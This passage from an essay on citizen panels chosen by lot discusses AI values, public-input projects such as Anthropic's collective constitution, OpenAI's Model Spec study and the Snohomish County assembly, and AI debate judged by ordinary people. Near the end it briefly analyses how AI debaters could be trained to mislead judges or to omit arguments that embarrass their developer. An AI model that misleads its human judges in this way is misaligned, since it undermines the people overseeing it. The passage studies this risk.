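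A third answer is everyone the decision affects. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) suggests something like this for data. An assembly drawn from the people whose data a company wants to use, for example to train an AI model, would decide whether to consent on behalf of them all. For the tutor, the affected group would include students, parents and teachers, whether or not they chose to use it. This answer fits the moral question best but is the hardest to carry out, because nobody has a list of these people or reliable figures for setting quotas.

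If a tutor is sold worldwide and a panel of 100 matches the world's population, only about one panel in fifteen would include anyone from Ireland. Separate panels in each country would usually make more sense for a question like this one, because the law and ideas about parental authority vary so much between countries. The company would then have to accept that its tutor keeps secrets in one country and passes them on in another.

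Matching a panel to a country's demographics does not replace sampling people from that country. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used LEXIMIN to select 145 people from an existing pool of 1,394 who had rated AI answers. The panel met American quotas on seven traits, including religion and marital status, but only 56 of its members were in the United States. A model trained on the panel's ratings followed the principles from Anthropic's American public-input project better than one trained on the whole pool's ratings, winning 62 percent of comparisons. This result is encouraging for quotas, but an AI model judged the comparisons and the researchers drew only one panel. On the tutor question, a British parent might well disagree with an American of the same age, religion and education.

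### Which traits should have quotas?

Sana and colleagues acknowledge that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values. Having a teenage child probably predicts someone's view of the tutor better than their region does. Religion and politics may also matter, and many assemblies already balance for politics.

A more direct method would be to ask volunteers how much privacy a 15-year-old should have from his parents, then choose a panel whose answers match the split in a national survey that asked the same question. A panel that begins with the same split as the public is more likely to reflect informed public judgment, and any later shift in its views is easier to attribute to the debate. The developer should not write the question, because its wording would affect who gets a seat. Volunteers could also lie, and organisers cannot check an opinion the way they can check an address.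 A campaign group could tell its members to claim whichever view was scarce in the pool to raise their chances of selection.

Extra quotas also leave fewer possible panels and usually make individual chances less equal. All eight lotteries on which MAXENTROPY failed had quotas on at least eight traits. For the tutor, a reasonable set might be age, sex, education, region, having a teenage child, the question about privacy, and trust in AI. Trust in AI is included because people who distrust AI are probably the least willing to spend a day listening to two AI systems argue. Organisers could measure other attitudes without setting quotas on them, and publish how the panel compares with the public. They could also pay a random sample of those who ignored the invitation to answer the same questions, which would show how different the missing 94 percent are.

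## Does drawing judges by lot make their verdicts legitimate?

Suppose the draw goes well, and 58 of the 100 panellists vote that the tutor should keep the boy's confidence. His mother was not on the panel and would have voted the other way. The verdict is morally legitimate if she has good reason to accept it despite disagreeing. Survey researchers measure legitimacy by whether she and others like her actually accept it.

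People may accept a rigged verdict because they don't know it was rigged, or reject a fair one because they lost. Germann (2025), in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, treats legitimacy as fundamentally a belief, which experiments can measure. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, points out that only arguments, not citizens' beliefs about legitimacy, can settle whether citizens ought to defer to a panel.

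### The case for the lottery

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, bases much of her case on equality. Winning an election takes money, contacts and confidence, while a lottery gives a cleaner the same chance of power as a barrister, at least before self-selection distorts it. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) applied the idea to AI. Landemore also values panels that resemble the public. She thinks, much as Aristotle did, that a varied group can solve problems that a group of similar people would miss. On the tutor question, the panel might include both a father who has found cannabis in a schoolbag and a woman who once confided in a teacher and regretted it.

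Alexander Guerrero, a philosopher at Rutgers, worries most about capture. Voters who know little about an issue can't tell whether politicians have served them well, which leaves the politicians free to serve whoever funds their campaigns. People chosen by lot have no campaigns to fund. In the Rutgers interview *Replacing elections with random selection could free the legislature*, he predicts that ending elections would loosen wealthy corporations' hold on lawmaking. His book *Lottocracy* (2024) proposes 20 bodies of 450 people, each responsible for one area of policy and replacing a third of its members every year. Boston Review's review of the book, also titled *Lottocracy*, describes the plan in detail but finds the case for it unconvincing. Still, an AI company is the kind of rich, well-informed interest that worries Guerrero.

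The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll, in which organisers survey a random sample, give it balanced information and time for discussion, and then survey it again. He argues that the second survey shows what the whole public would think if it had the same opportunity, much as doctors use a drug trial to infer how a treatment would affect everyone else. If he is right, a good panel provides evidence of informed public judgment, which would be very useful to a developer. But it doesn't follow that the people in the sample have any authority over the rest of the public.

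### An equal chance of ruling others

*The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), by Cristina Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati, is the longest attack on these arguments. Pénigaud de Mourgues reviews the book in *The Oasis and the Mirage* and compares its claims with what he saw at two French citizens' assemblies.

Lafont and Urbinati deny that an equal chance of being selected amounts to political equality. In a country of 50 million adults, each adult has a one in 500,000 chance of being drawn for a panel of 100. They argue that the lottery gives people an equal chance of imposing their will on everybody else. In an election, by contrast, all voters help to choose between competing programmes, and their choice limits what the winners can do until the next election.

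This is a serious objection to replacing parliaments. It has less force against a panel on the tutor, because without the panel the company's staff would probably decide. The mother has no vote at the company, so even a tiny chance of serving on a panel is an improvement for her. But if a legislature is willing to settle the question by law, the comparison with elections applies again, and the panel looks like a poor substitute.

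### Must everyone else defer blindly?

Lafont's best-known objection to powerful panels is that they require "blind deference" from everyone outside them. By her definition, people defer blindly when they have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made themselves, given the relevant information and some thought. Choosing a candidate by tossing a coin is blind in this sense, but voting for a party because it shares your values isn't, even if you know nothing about most of the issues it will decide. A panel contains people who share an outsider's values and people who don't, and the outsider can't tell beforehand which group will win. Deference is still blind if the panel is likely to be correct, because a correct decision might go against the outsider's values.

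The political theorist Robert Goodin replied with the mathematical result that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives people their way more often than any other rule. Lafont accepts that someone who defers for this reason is not deferring blindly. But she also says that outsiders have no more reason to think that a panel's majority shares their values than that its minority does. That claim seems too strong. If the panel matches informed public judgment and splits 58 to 42, a person picked at random from the public has a 58 percent chance of agreeing with the majority on reflection, and the odds improve as the split widens. These odds don't apply to a parent who already knows that her religion puts her in the minority, so Goodin's reply works best for people whose views are ordinary or not yet formed.

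Lafont also argues that people can obey a decision without knowing the reasons for it, but they need to know those reasons to make it their own. Her example is a vote to allow gene editing of human embryos. The vote might rest on the belief that editing is harmless or that its benefits outweigh its risks, and each belief has different consequences for other questions.

An AI system trained on verdicts faces a similar difficulty. A panel might protect the boy's confidence because teenagers have a right to privacy, or because telling parents about cannabis rarely helps. If another student confides that she has been starving herself, her right to privacy is still a reason for silence, but telling her parents might help. The tutor can't learn from the vote alone which reason to apply. Asking panellists for their reasons may not be enough, because Pénigaud de Mourgues found that assembly members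 often struggled to explain why they had changed their minds. Organisers might learn more by having the panel vote on several variations of the case.

Lafont would keep panels but have them inform the public, for instance by setting out the main arguments before a referendum, or help campaigners challenge a policy. Fishkin objects that high-quality discussion among millions of people is usually unrealistic, and that a panel with no direct link to decision-makers is likely to achieve nothing. Lafont answers that a second-best method should still bring people closer to governing themselves, and that handing decisions to a few of them does the opposite. *How Dysfunctional Must Real-World Democracies Become* takes a middle position, suggesting that a gradual move to a mixed system would largely meet her concerns. A developer could follow that advice by publishing the verdict and the arguments,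 then allowing some months for objections before the rule takes effect.

### Who answers for the verdict?

Politicians who decide badly can lose their seats, but panellists chosen by lot face no such penalty. Lafont and Urbinati complain that these panellists may decide "as they see fit", and that nobody has explained whether they speak for themselves or for others like them. The two critics think defending a panel by its resemblance to the public makes matters worse. If the panel already embodies the people, it has no need to justify itself to them, and anyone who disagrees starts to look like an outsider, which is the same reasoning populist leaders use.

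Pénigaud de Mourgues doubts that any supporter of sortition would say "You must obey me, because I am like you". He argues that an unelected panel would have to win consent, probably by giving reasons. He adds that theorists never quite settled how elected representatives should behave either.

His observations support both sides. He attended the final sessions of France's climate convention and all of its end-of-life convention. The great majority of climate members who answered a questionnaire said they represented themselves or people like them. By the end, they trusted the general public even less than they trusted the government. Some members of the end-of-life convention wrote a manifesto to their fellow citizens, so members can feel a duty to outsiders, but they don't seem to do so automatically.

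Guerrero sees an advantage in panellists not facing re-election, because people with no career to protect are harder to corrupt. But it also means that somebody else must answer for the verdict. In the tutor's case this should be the company, which parents can sue and governments can regulate. Otherwise, if the tutor keeps quiet about a boy who then comes to harm, the company could blame the citizens' verdict.

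### Who writes the question?

A panel can be representative, honest and independent, and still do what its organisers want. Pénigaud de Mourgues describes members who were grateful to their hosts, easily led, and "alarmingly unaware" of how much the organisers shaped their work. Facilitators were the real "masterminds" of the discussions, and hardly anyone checked what they did. He also cites earlier research suggesting that members' opinions change more because of the information they receive than because of their discussions, which would give whoever writes the briefing more influence than any panellist.

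This especially weakens Fishkin's claim. Just as a drug trial shows what a drug does, whether or not it is good medicine, a panel shows what the public would think after this briefing and this debate. If the briefing is slanted, a perfectly representative panel will accurately show what a misled public would think.

A company that chooses the debate questions could ask whether the tutor should tell parents about drug use but never ask whether a tutor should encourage students to confide in it in the first place. It could also put ten questions to panels and publicise only the three answers it liked. If the company trains both debaters, it could make them less likely to raise arguments that would embarrass it.

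Competition between the debaters offers some protection, but a debater gains only from points that hurt its opponent more than itself. Suppose the company stores everything students confide in the tutor and uses it to improve its products. That might be the most important fact about the tutor, but it would count equally against both telling the parents and keeping quiet, so neither debater would have a reason to bring it up. Even an honest debate between well-matched systems could therefore leave out faults that both answers share.

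Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* considers the related problem of AI models drafting principles from the public's views. If a single model wrote the draft, all the justifications would come from one interested party. Several models arguing with each other would leave a useful record of the positions they took and abandoned, but a few companies would still control them all.

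An independent body could take over these powers from the company. It could choose the questions, including some that the public had petitioned for, and publish the ones it rejected. It could have another developer, or a group opposed to the product, prepare one of the debaters. Before voting, panellists could question both debaters, call a witness of their own and send back a question they thought badly framed. Lafont supports a similar idea for legislation, in which citizens start the process and an assembly examines their proposals. The independent body would still have the power to set the agenda, but it would have less to gain than the company from a particular verdict.

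Some political theorists share Guerrero's fear of capture but conclude that lotteries suit narrow oversight better than policymaking, since a narrow task gives organisers fewer ways to influence the result. An AI company might, for example, have a panel judge whether it kept its promises about the tutor. Such a panel would be harder to steer, but it couldn't settle how much privacy a 15-year-old should have.

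### A one-day panel and a ten-year argument

Critics also make the broader argument that sortition and deliberation offer too narrow a picture of democracy. In their view, people rarely form political views by reasoning on their own and then discussing their conclusions with strangers. They form them in unions, churches, parties and campaigns, which also teach them to bargain. Losers accept defeat partly because they expect another chance, which a panel that meets once and disbands doesn't offer.

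People with a stake in the outcome, rather than people chosen at random, worked out how the American system for allocating donated kidneys should operate. Doctors, patients and donor families disagreed bitterly about how an algorithm should rank people on the waiting list. As David Robinson recounts in *Voices in the Code*, they took about ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could live with. They kept arguing because the result mattered to them, and over time they came to understand each other's positions.

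The critics allow citizen panels a supporting role, which seems about right for the tutor. A parents' association could notice if the company quietly changed the rule a year later, when a panel would have disbanded. But AI changes a lot in ten years, and organised groups best represent people who are already organised. There may be no association for 15-year-olds who smoke cannabis and want to tell someone. One sensible combination would let parents' groups, teachers' unions and student councils propose the questions and supply arguments, and have a panel drawn by lot judge those arguments.

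### Do people outside the panel accept its decisions?

Researchers have mostly tested acceptance by describing an imaginary decision to people and varying how it was made. Germann ran such an experiment with 1,308 people in Ireland in late 2022, using a decision about a basic income of €200 a week for every adult. Some participants read that parliament had decided alone, and others that a randomly selected assembly had advised it first. All of them read that the decision went against their own view, and those told of an assembly read that it had recommended that decision.

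Even these losers found the process fairer and the decision easier to accept when the assembly closely matched the population. Both measures rose by 0.17, about 60 percent of a standard deviation, which is a large effect for a few sentences of text. The gain shrank when participants read that the assembly was unrepresentative.

| Assembly described to participants | Gain in perceived fairness | Gain in acceptance |
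|---|---|---|
| Closely matched the population | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 5 points too many graduates | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 5 points too many people who disagreed with the participant | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 20 points too many graduates | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 20 points too many people who disagreed with the participant | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Gaps of this size are common in real assemblies. Germann's results suggest that quotas on attitudes are worthwhile, because a large imbalance in opinion removed the whole benefit, while a large surplus of graduates removed only part of it. Graduates showed no sign of preferring the assemblies with too many graduates.

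The public seldom hears about such biases. The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had too many middle-class and highly educated members, but the Irish media paid little attention to this. An AI developer could therefore win public acceptance for an unrepresentative panel by not disclosing who is on it. Measures of public acceptance would then show the panel as legitimate even though it lacked moral legitimacy, which is a good reason to publish the panel's make-up.

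People also care whether the panel's advice is followed. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) reports a similar experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland. The gains were largely limited to cases where the final decision followed the assembly's advice, and it made no difference whether politicians or referendum voters overruled it. Most of the gains came from people with little trust in politics. The French government rejected 53 percent of the climate convention's recommendations and diluted or changed another 37 percent. An AI company that treated a panel's advice the same way should expect to gain little legitimacy from consulting it.

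Neither Irish experiment can show how much acceptance depends on liking the outcome, because every participant was on the losing side. The researchers designed them this way because earlier studies had found that winners tend to accept a decision however it was made. Pilet et al. (2023) surveyed people in 15 Western European countries and found that support for citizens' assemblies was strongest among those with less education, low confidence in their own political competence, and hostility to elites. Support also depended partly on what people expected the assemblies to decide, so some of the enthusiasm for panels may fade once they produce verdicts their supporters dislike.

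A panel's design can make its verdicts seem a little more legitimate. In *Catching the Deliberative Wave*, Goldberg and Bächtiger showed 2,039 people in Germany imaginary assemblies that differed in several features, and respondents tended to favour larger assemblies over smaller ones. A study of Northern Irish attitudes by Pow, van Dijk and Marien found that people were more willing to accept an assembly's decision if they saw its members as "like them", even after allowing for whether they liked the result. Lafont notes that respondents in that study wanted members who resembled them on the trait most relevant to the issue, but also wanted the opposing camp included. This is encouraging because it suggests that people want a fair contest more than a panel of allies.

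These experiments all concern public decisions, mostly in settings with an elected parliament. A private company has no comparable standing, and AI debaters might make people even more suspicious. The 60 percent figure suggests that lotteries can help people accept decisions that go against them, but it is not a forecast for verdicts on AI.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious proposal for using citizens chosen by lot in AI concerns how fast companies should develop it. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower progress at the frontier, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argue that such agreement won't stop the race unless each company and government can trust the others to keep to it.

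Landemore and Tang compare AI development to a stag hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 10, a hare is worth 4, and waiting for a stag that escapes is worth nothing. A hunter should stay if he thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that all the others will. Nobody needs to force him to stay if he is confident that the others will. In AI, the stag is a pace slow enough to be safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

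Confidence requires inspection by an observer whom every side trusts. Both companies have promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. But the companies would hire these evaluators and set the risk limits themselves, so a rival government has little reason to trust the results. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

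Landemore's essay of August 2026 describes how such an assembly might come about. A quick online consultation run with AI models would produce draft principles, which she concedes would have limited legitimacy. Online discussions between people would then improve the draft. Finally, assemblies in many countries would feed into a global one, ideally convened by the United Nations, which could approve, amend or replace the text. No court would enforce the result. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it would rely on the damage a government's reputation would suffer if it ignored the text.

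The argument for an independent observer is strong, but it's less clear that the observer should be a random sample of humanity. Checking whether a company has slowed down takes technical skill, and the assembly would have to rely for that on the evaluators it was supposed to make credible. The assembly itself would judge how much risk is worth taking. Matching the world's population might also make it less credible to the two governments that matter most, those of the United States and China. A panel of 100 chosen that way would have about 17 members from China and 4 from the United States. Washington might reject the verdict for that reason, and might doubt that the Chinese members could safely contradict their government. Beijing could doubt an assembly that met in a Western city and relied on American AI models.

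## What happened when AI developers asked the public about values?

AI companies have mostly asked the public how a chatbot should behave, which is a narrower question than how fast AI should be developed. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each consulted a thousand or more people about this, while Taiwan's government and a county in Washington State have asked randomly invited residents about AI. These projects are the best evidence so far of how a developer might treat a panel's verdict on the AI tutor.

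### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that helps the public influence AI, trained a language model on rules that ordinary Americans had written and voted on. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues say they believe it was the first model trained this way. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the American population in age, gender, income and region, but did not choose them by lot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), they were invited to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

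Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own, but can't reply to each other. They had to vote 30 times before adding a statement, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. Staff removed all but 275 of the statements, and most people had voted on only a small fraction of even those.

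To choose among the 275, the team used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis compares everyone's votes and sorts people with similar records into opinion groups, of which there were two in this case. For each statement *s*, it estimates the share of each group that would agree and multiplies the shares together:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

Each additional group adds a term. The score is 0 if any group has no members who agree, and 1 if everyone in every group agrees.

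Suppose group A is twice the size of group B. If 86 percent of each group agree with a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. If 98 percent of A and 64 percent of B agree with a second statement, it scores 0.98 × 0.64 = 0.63, although slightly more people agree with it overall. The team's cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would enter the constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because the multiplication gives a large minority something close to a veto. But the multiplication protects only the groups that the software finds, so a religious minority of 3 percent, spread across both groups, would hardly affect the score.

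The same arithmetic keeps contested questions out of the constitution. If 58 percent of each group wanted the tutor to keep the boy's secret, that rule would score 0.34 and the opposite rule would score 0.18, so the constitution would contain neither.

Huang and colleagues found little polarisation. On the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing were about 75 percentage points apart. They take this as a sign that public input could overcome partisan divides. But general principles, such as that an AI should be respectful, are easy to agree on. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people who share a principle may still disagree about how to apply it, and that letting participants deliberate might have produced a more considered result.

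### The choices that staff made

The researchers made many decisions about how to collect and use the public's statements, and they are unusually open about them. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. Then they merged duplicates and reworded the statements as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

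The moderators removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but the tutor can message parents, so the panel would have to decide nearly the same question.

The team also gave every principle equal weight and left the model to settle conflicts between them. A constitution could therefore require a tutor both to respect privacy and to protect people from harm, with no guidance on which comes first when a 15-year-old mentions cannabis. Huang and colleagues say that such trade-offs will need much more human input, and a panel's verdict could provide some of it.

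### What the public's rules changed

In the training method, Constitutional AI, a model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Training then favours the kind of answer that wins. The public therefore wrote the principles, and an AI applied them. The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, with the same data, number of training steps and random seeds.

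About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour.

The two models were about equally capable, scoring 72.3 and 72.4 percent on a general knowledge test and 85.6 and 85.2 percent on school mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. Human raters saw little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. At the largest gap they found, one model would win about 53 of 100 comparisons.

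On survey questions about politics, the model trained on the public's rules gave answers that were 2 to 3 points less representative of Americans across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because its constitution stressed impartiality, so it declined to give an opinion more often. What people want from an AI can differ from their own opinions, so the panel should judge what the tutor ought to do, not what the panellists would do in its place.

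The experiment shows that public input can change a model, but the researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow any specific principle. A developer that turned a panel's verdict into a rule would need to test the tutor on many versions of the boy's story before claiming to have carried out the verdict.

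### OpenAI's ten teams

OpenAI began by offering outside teams ten grants of $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, 2024).

The winners differed most in what they asked people for. The Democratic Fine-Tuning team built a chatbot that took participants through scenarios and turned their answers into "value cards", which they could review. The Case Law team held workshops where experts worked out which considerations mattered in particular cases. Inclusive.AI gave people voting tokens to spread across statements, so they could show how strongly they felt. Collective Dialogues looked for policies that opposing camps could all support. Every guideline from its American sessions had more than 72 percent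 support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, even those on vaccine information. Another team, Generative Social Choice, tried to represent the range of opinion with a few statements instead of one compromise.

OpenAI found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. It concluded that a consultation should try to reach people's more stable values and be repeated often enough to catch real changes. Some of these changes may have come from people who had never thought about the question before. A developer with a 58 percent verdict on the tutor should therefore check whether the same panellists would vote the same way two weeks later.

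OpenAI also reported that some teams' online recruits were more optimistic about AI than other people and more enthusiastic about what the models did. Most teams had serious difficulty reaching people who were not online. This is evidence that people who distrust AI are less likely to volunteer, which is a worry for the tutor panel. A postal invitation reaches more of them, but they may still decline.

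Agreement had limits even in the most successful project. Every Collective Dialogues session included a few people who thought it was wrong to stop an AI from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and the majority outvoted them. Participants were nervous about AI helping to write policy. They trusted the process more when people did some of the work, for example when experts edited AI-drafted clauses or participants took a final vote. This preference is mildly encouraging for AI debates, where people would have the last word, but none of these teams reported using AI advocates.

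### Public input to the Model Spec

After the grants, OpenAI set up a team called Collective Alignment to bring public views into its models. Much of the team's work has concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions early pilots in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

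A larger study followed in August. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with that ranking about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

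The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences. The model that applied the spec had been trained on human preference data, so it may have interpreted vague passages in whatever way people tend to like. OpenAI acknowledges this possibility, and also that its choice of prompts shaped the results.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a model looked for patterns in the rankings, drafted changes and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. Only the researcher noticed that people wanted the AI to recognise indirect hints of suicidal intent. A tutor would need to recognise them too, since teenagers rarely say outright that they are in danger.

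OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which proposals to accept, weighing them against safety policy and practical limits. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), they accepted a change on political content for broad audiences but rejected requests for politically tailored content and for erotica. They may have had good reasons for the rejections. Participants had judged each answer in isolation, and OpenAI points out that they had no occasion to consider what could happen if millions of people received tailored political messages. However, the company never took its final proposals back to the participants to check that it had understood their views.

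In January 2026 OpenAI released a dataset meant to record why people prefer one answer to another. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) drew on the same participants, who had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The full dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. A shorter version keeps at most four per prompt, selected for high ratings and compatibility with one another.

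The shorter version shows how a summary can hide a dispute. When the prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants on average approved both of assessing its effects on gender equality and of keeping to the economic advantages without moral commentary. The shorter version kept only the first instruction. In a follow-up study with 982 people, scores based on these criteria matched the crowd's average ranking on about three quarters of comparisons, but matched an individual's choice on only a little over 60 percent.

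Recording reasons is still an improvement on counting votes. If panellists rated criteria such as "protects the student's trust" after an AI debate, the company would know better what to do when another student confides something different.

OpenAI still decides what goes into the Model Spec. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at OpenAI can propose changes and that a broad group of internal stakeholders approves the final text. Public input is one of several sources of ideas.

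### Forums where people talked to each other

Meta's participants discussed the questions together, unlike Anthropic's participants and those OpenAI consulted on its Model Spec. For its Community Forums, Meta worked with Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford and used his Deliberative Poll. In October 2023, about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how AI chatbots should behave. They read arguments for and against each proposal, talked in small online groups and questioned experts. Most accepted, for example, that a chatbot could draw on past conversations if users knew about it. Meta treated the results as advice, and it is hard to trace any particular change in its models to them.

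The Collective Intelligence Project has continued on a larger scale. Its *Democracy and AI* reports six "Global Dialogues" in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries. In a separate project, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped define political bias in AI. They produced 107 criteria for testing models, with more than 70 percent agreement across the political groups. Tests like these are useful to the public because outsiders can run them without a company's permission.

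Taiwan's assembly on online fraud has the best claim to have changed a law. The digital ministry held "alignment assemblies" with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023, and in 2024 turned to online fraud, including advertisements that used AI-generated likenesses of celebrities. The government texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers to mirror the population. They met online in small groups. That summer, parliament passed a law requiring platforms to verify who pays for advertisements and making them liable for some losses. Tang, the minister at the time of the assembly, gives the assembly much of the credit. But hardly anyone defends fraud, so the case is weak evidence of how a panel would handle a real conflict of values.

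### The lottery in Snohomish County

The 2026 Snohomish County assembly chose its members by a two-stage lottery, as a tutor panel would. The non-profit Civic Genius, which organised it, posted 15,000 letters to random addresses, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Members received $500 and childcare.

The organisers put the membership at 40, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) counted 29. The lower number fits the voting better, because one proposal received 79 percent, which matches 23 votes out of 29 but no whole number of votes out of 40.

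Over three weekends, members heard from academics, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway. They acted out scenes such as a 911 caller with a heart attack trying to get help from an obtuse AI operator. They drafted proposals in groups, commented on each other's drafts, and voted anonymously on their phones, with 80 percent needed to pass. The 35 proposals that passed included telling residents whenever they are dealing with an AI, leaving final decisions to humans, and creating an oversight board. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* adds that members wanted new systems tested in pilot projects first.

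Some members changed their minds. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI at all, and came to see its value for services such as translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who used AI every day, started to give more weight to its social effects. Their views moved closer together, though two people can't show how the whole group moved.

The assembly also shows how well-meaning organisers can narrow a discussion. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, complained that facilitators kept steering members away from the environmental cost of data centres. Civic Genius replied that it had to keep to what the county directly controlled. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own recommendations in their spare time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix. No county employees spoke either, because the county executive kept them away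 to protect the assembly's independence. As a result, members wrote rules for people they could not question. On the tutor panel, the company's engineers should probably answer factual questions but take no part in choosing the questions.

Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* that the council formally recognised the assembly's work in July. Council members had told KNKX that they would consider writing the recommendations into law, which is weaker than a promise to adopt them.

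### Nobody had to pick a winner

| Project | How people were chosen | Did they discuss? | Did they hear opposing arguments? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | Online sample with quotas | No | Only as statements to vote on | The training of one experimental model |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023–24 | Varied by team, often online | In some projects | Varied by team | OpenAI formed a new team |
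| OpenAI's Model Spec study, 2025 | About 1,000 recruits in 19 countries | No | They compared answers written from different viewpoints | Some parts of the Model Spec |
| Meta's forum, 2023 | Samples in four countries | Yes | Yes, in the briefing | No clear change in a model |
| Taiwan's assembly on fraud, 2024 | Random text messages, then a balanced sample | Yes | Mainly from one another | A law on online advertising, at least in part |
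| Snohomish County, 2026 | Two-stage lottery | Yes, over three weekends | From speakers and one another | 35 recommendations to the council |

These projects mostly asked people for principles, opinions or recommendations. None asked them to listen to two AI advocates and decide which had argued better. OpenAI's Model Spec study came closest, because a model had written several of the answers to represent different points of view. But the answers were not written as replies to each other, so if one exaggerated the harm done by cannabis, people would not have found a correction in the others.

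Looking for agreement made sense for companies that needed one set of rules for everybody, and it is cheaper than debating every question, but it left the hardest questions unresolved. Anthropic's method dropped statements that divided the groups, OpenAI put off some of its disagreements, and several dozen proposals in Snohomish County won a majority but fell short of 80 percent. A developer could use these questions as subjects for debate. One Snohomish proposal, which received 79 percent, said the county should use AI as a tool for its employees, not to replace whole departments or types of job. Even Rhodes, who described herself as "very against AI", thought the county couldn't justify keeping every employee while also paying for a system that did their work. If 29 people voted, the proposal failed by a single vote. A second panel could have heard one AI argue for it and another argue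 against it.

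## How well do ordinary people judge AI debates?

A second panel in Snohomish County would have needed to judge two AI advocates well to settle that proposal well. Researchers have tested ordinary people as judges of AI debates only a few times, nearly always on questions with known answers. In a 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues found that debate raised people's accuracy on scientific and technological questions from 41 to 58 percent, while consultancy did not help. Other experiments have had less encouraging results.

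### Debate as an amplifier

Irving and Askell suggest in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debate amplifies a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. People who can follow arguments they would never have thought of, and who correct their biases once these are pointed out, will judge better with debaters than alone. But if a judge welcomes anything that confirms her prejudices, the debaters have a reason to supply more of it, and she will judge worse. If this is right, there is a threshold of ability above which better debaters lead to better verdicts and below which they lead to worse ones.

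Irving and Askell suggest that debate works when judges are above some threshold of ability, but they call this only an intuition. There could be a wide grey area instead of a sharp threshold, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. Irving and Askell didn't know whether most people are above it.

This is why a representative panel might have a drawback. It includes people whom a developer looking for the best judges would never choose. To win a majority, a debater has to persuade the panellists in the middle. If the typical member of the public is below the threshold, training will therefore reward whatever misleads that person, and better debaters would make the problem worse.

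The threshold probably depends on both the judge and the debate's format. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the AI judge in their mathematics experiment, the solver and critic could exploit it much more easily. Letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level the stronger judge had reached without the reply.

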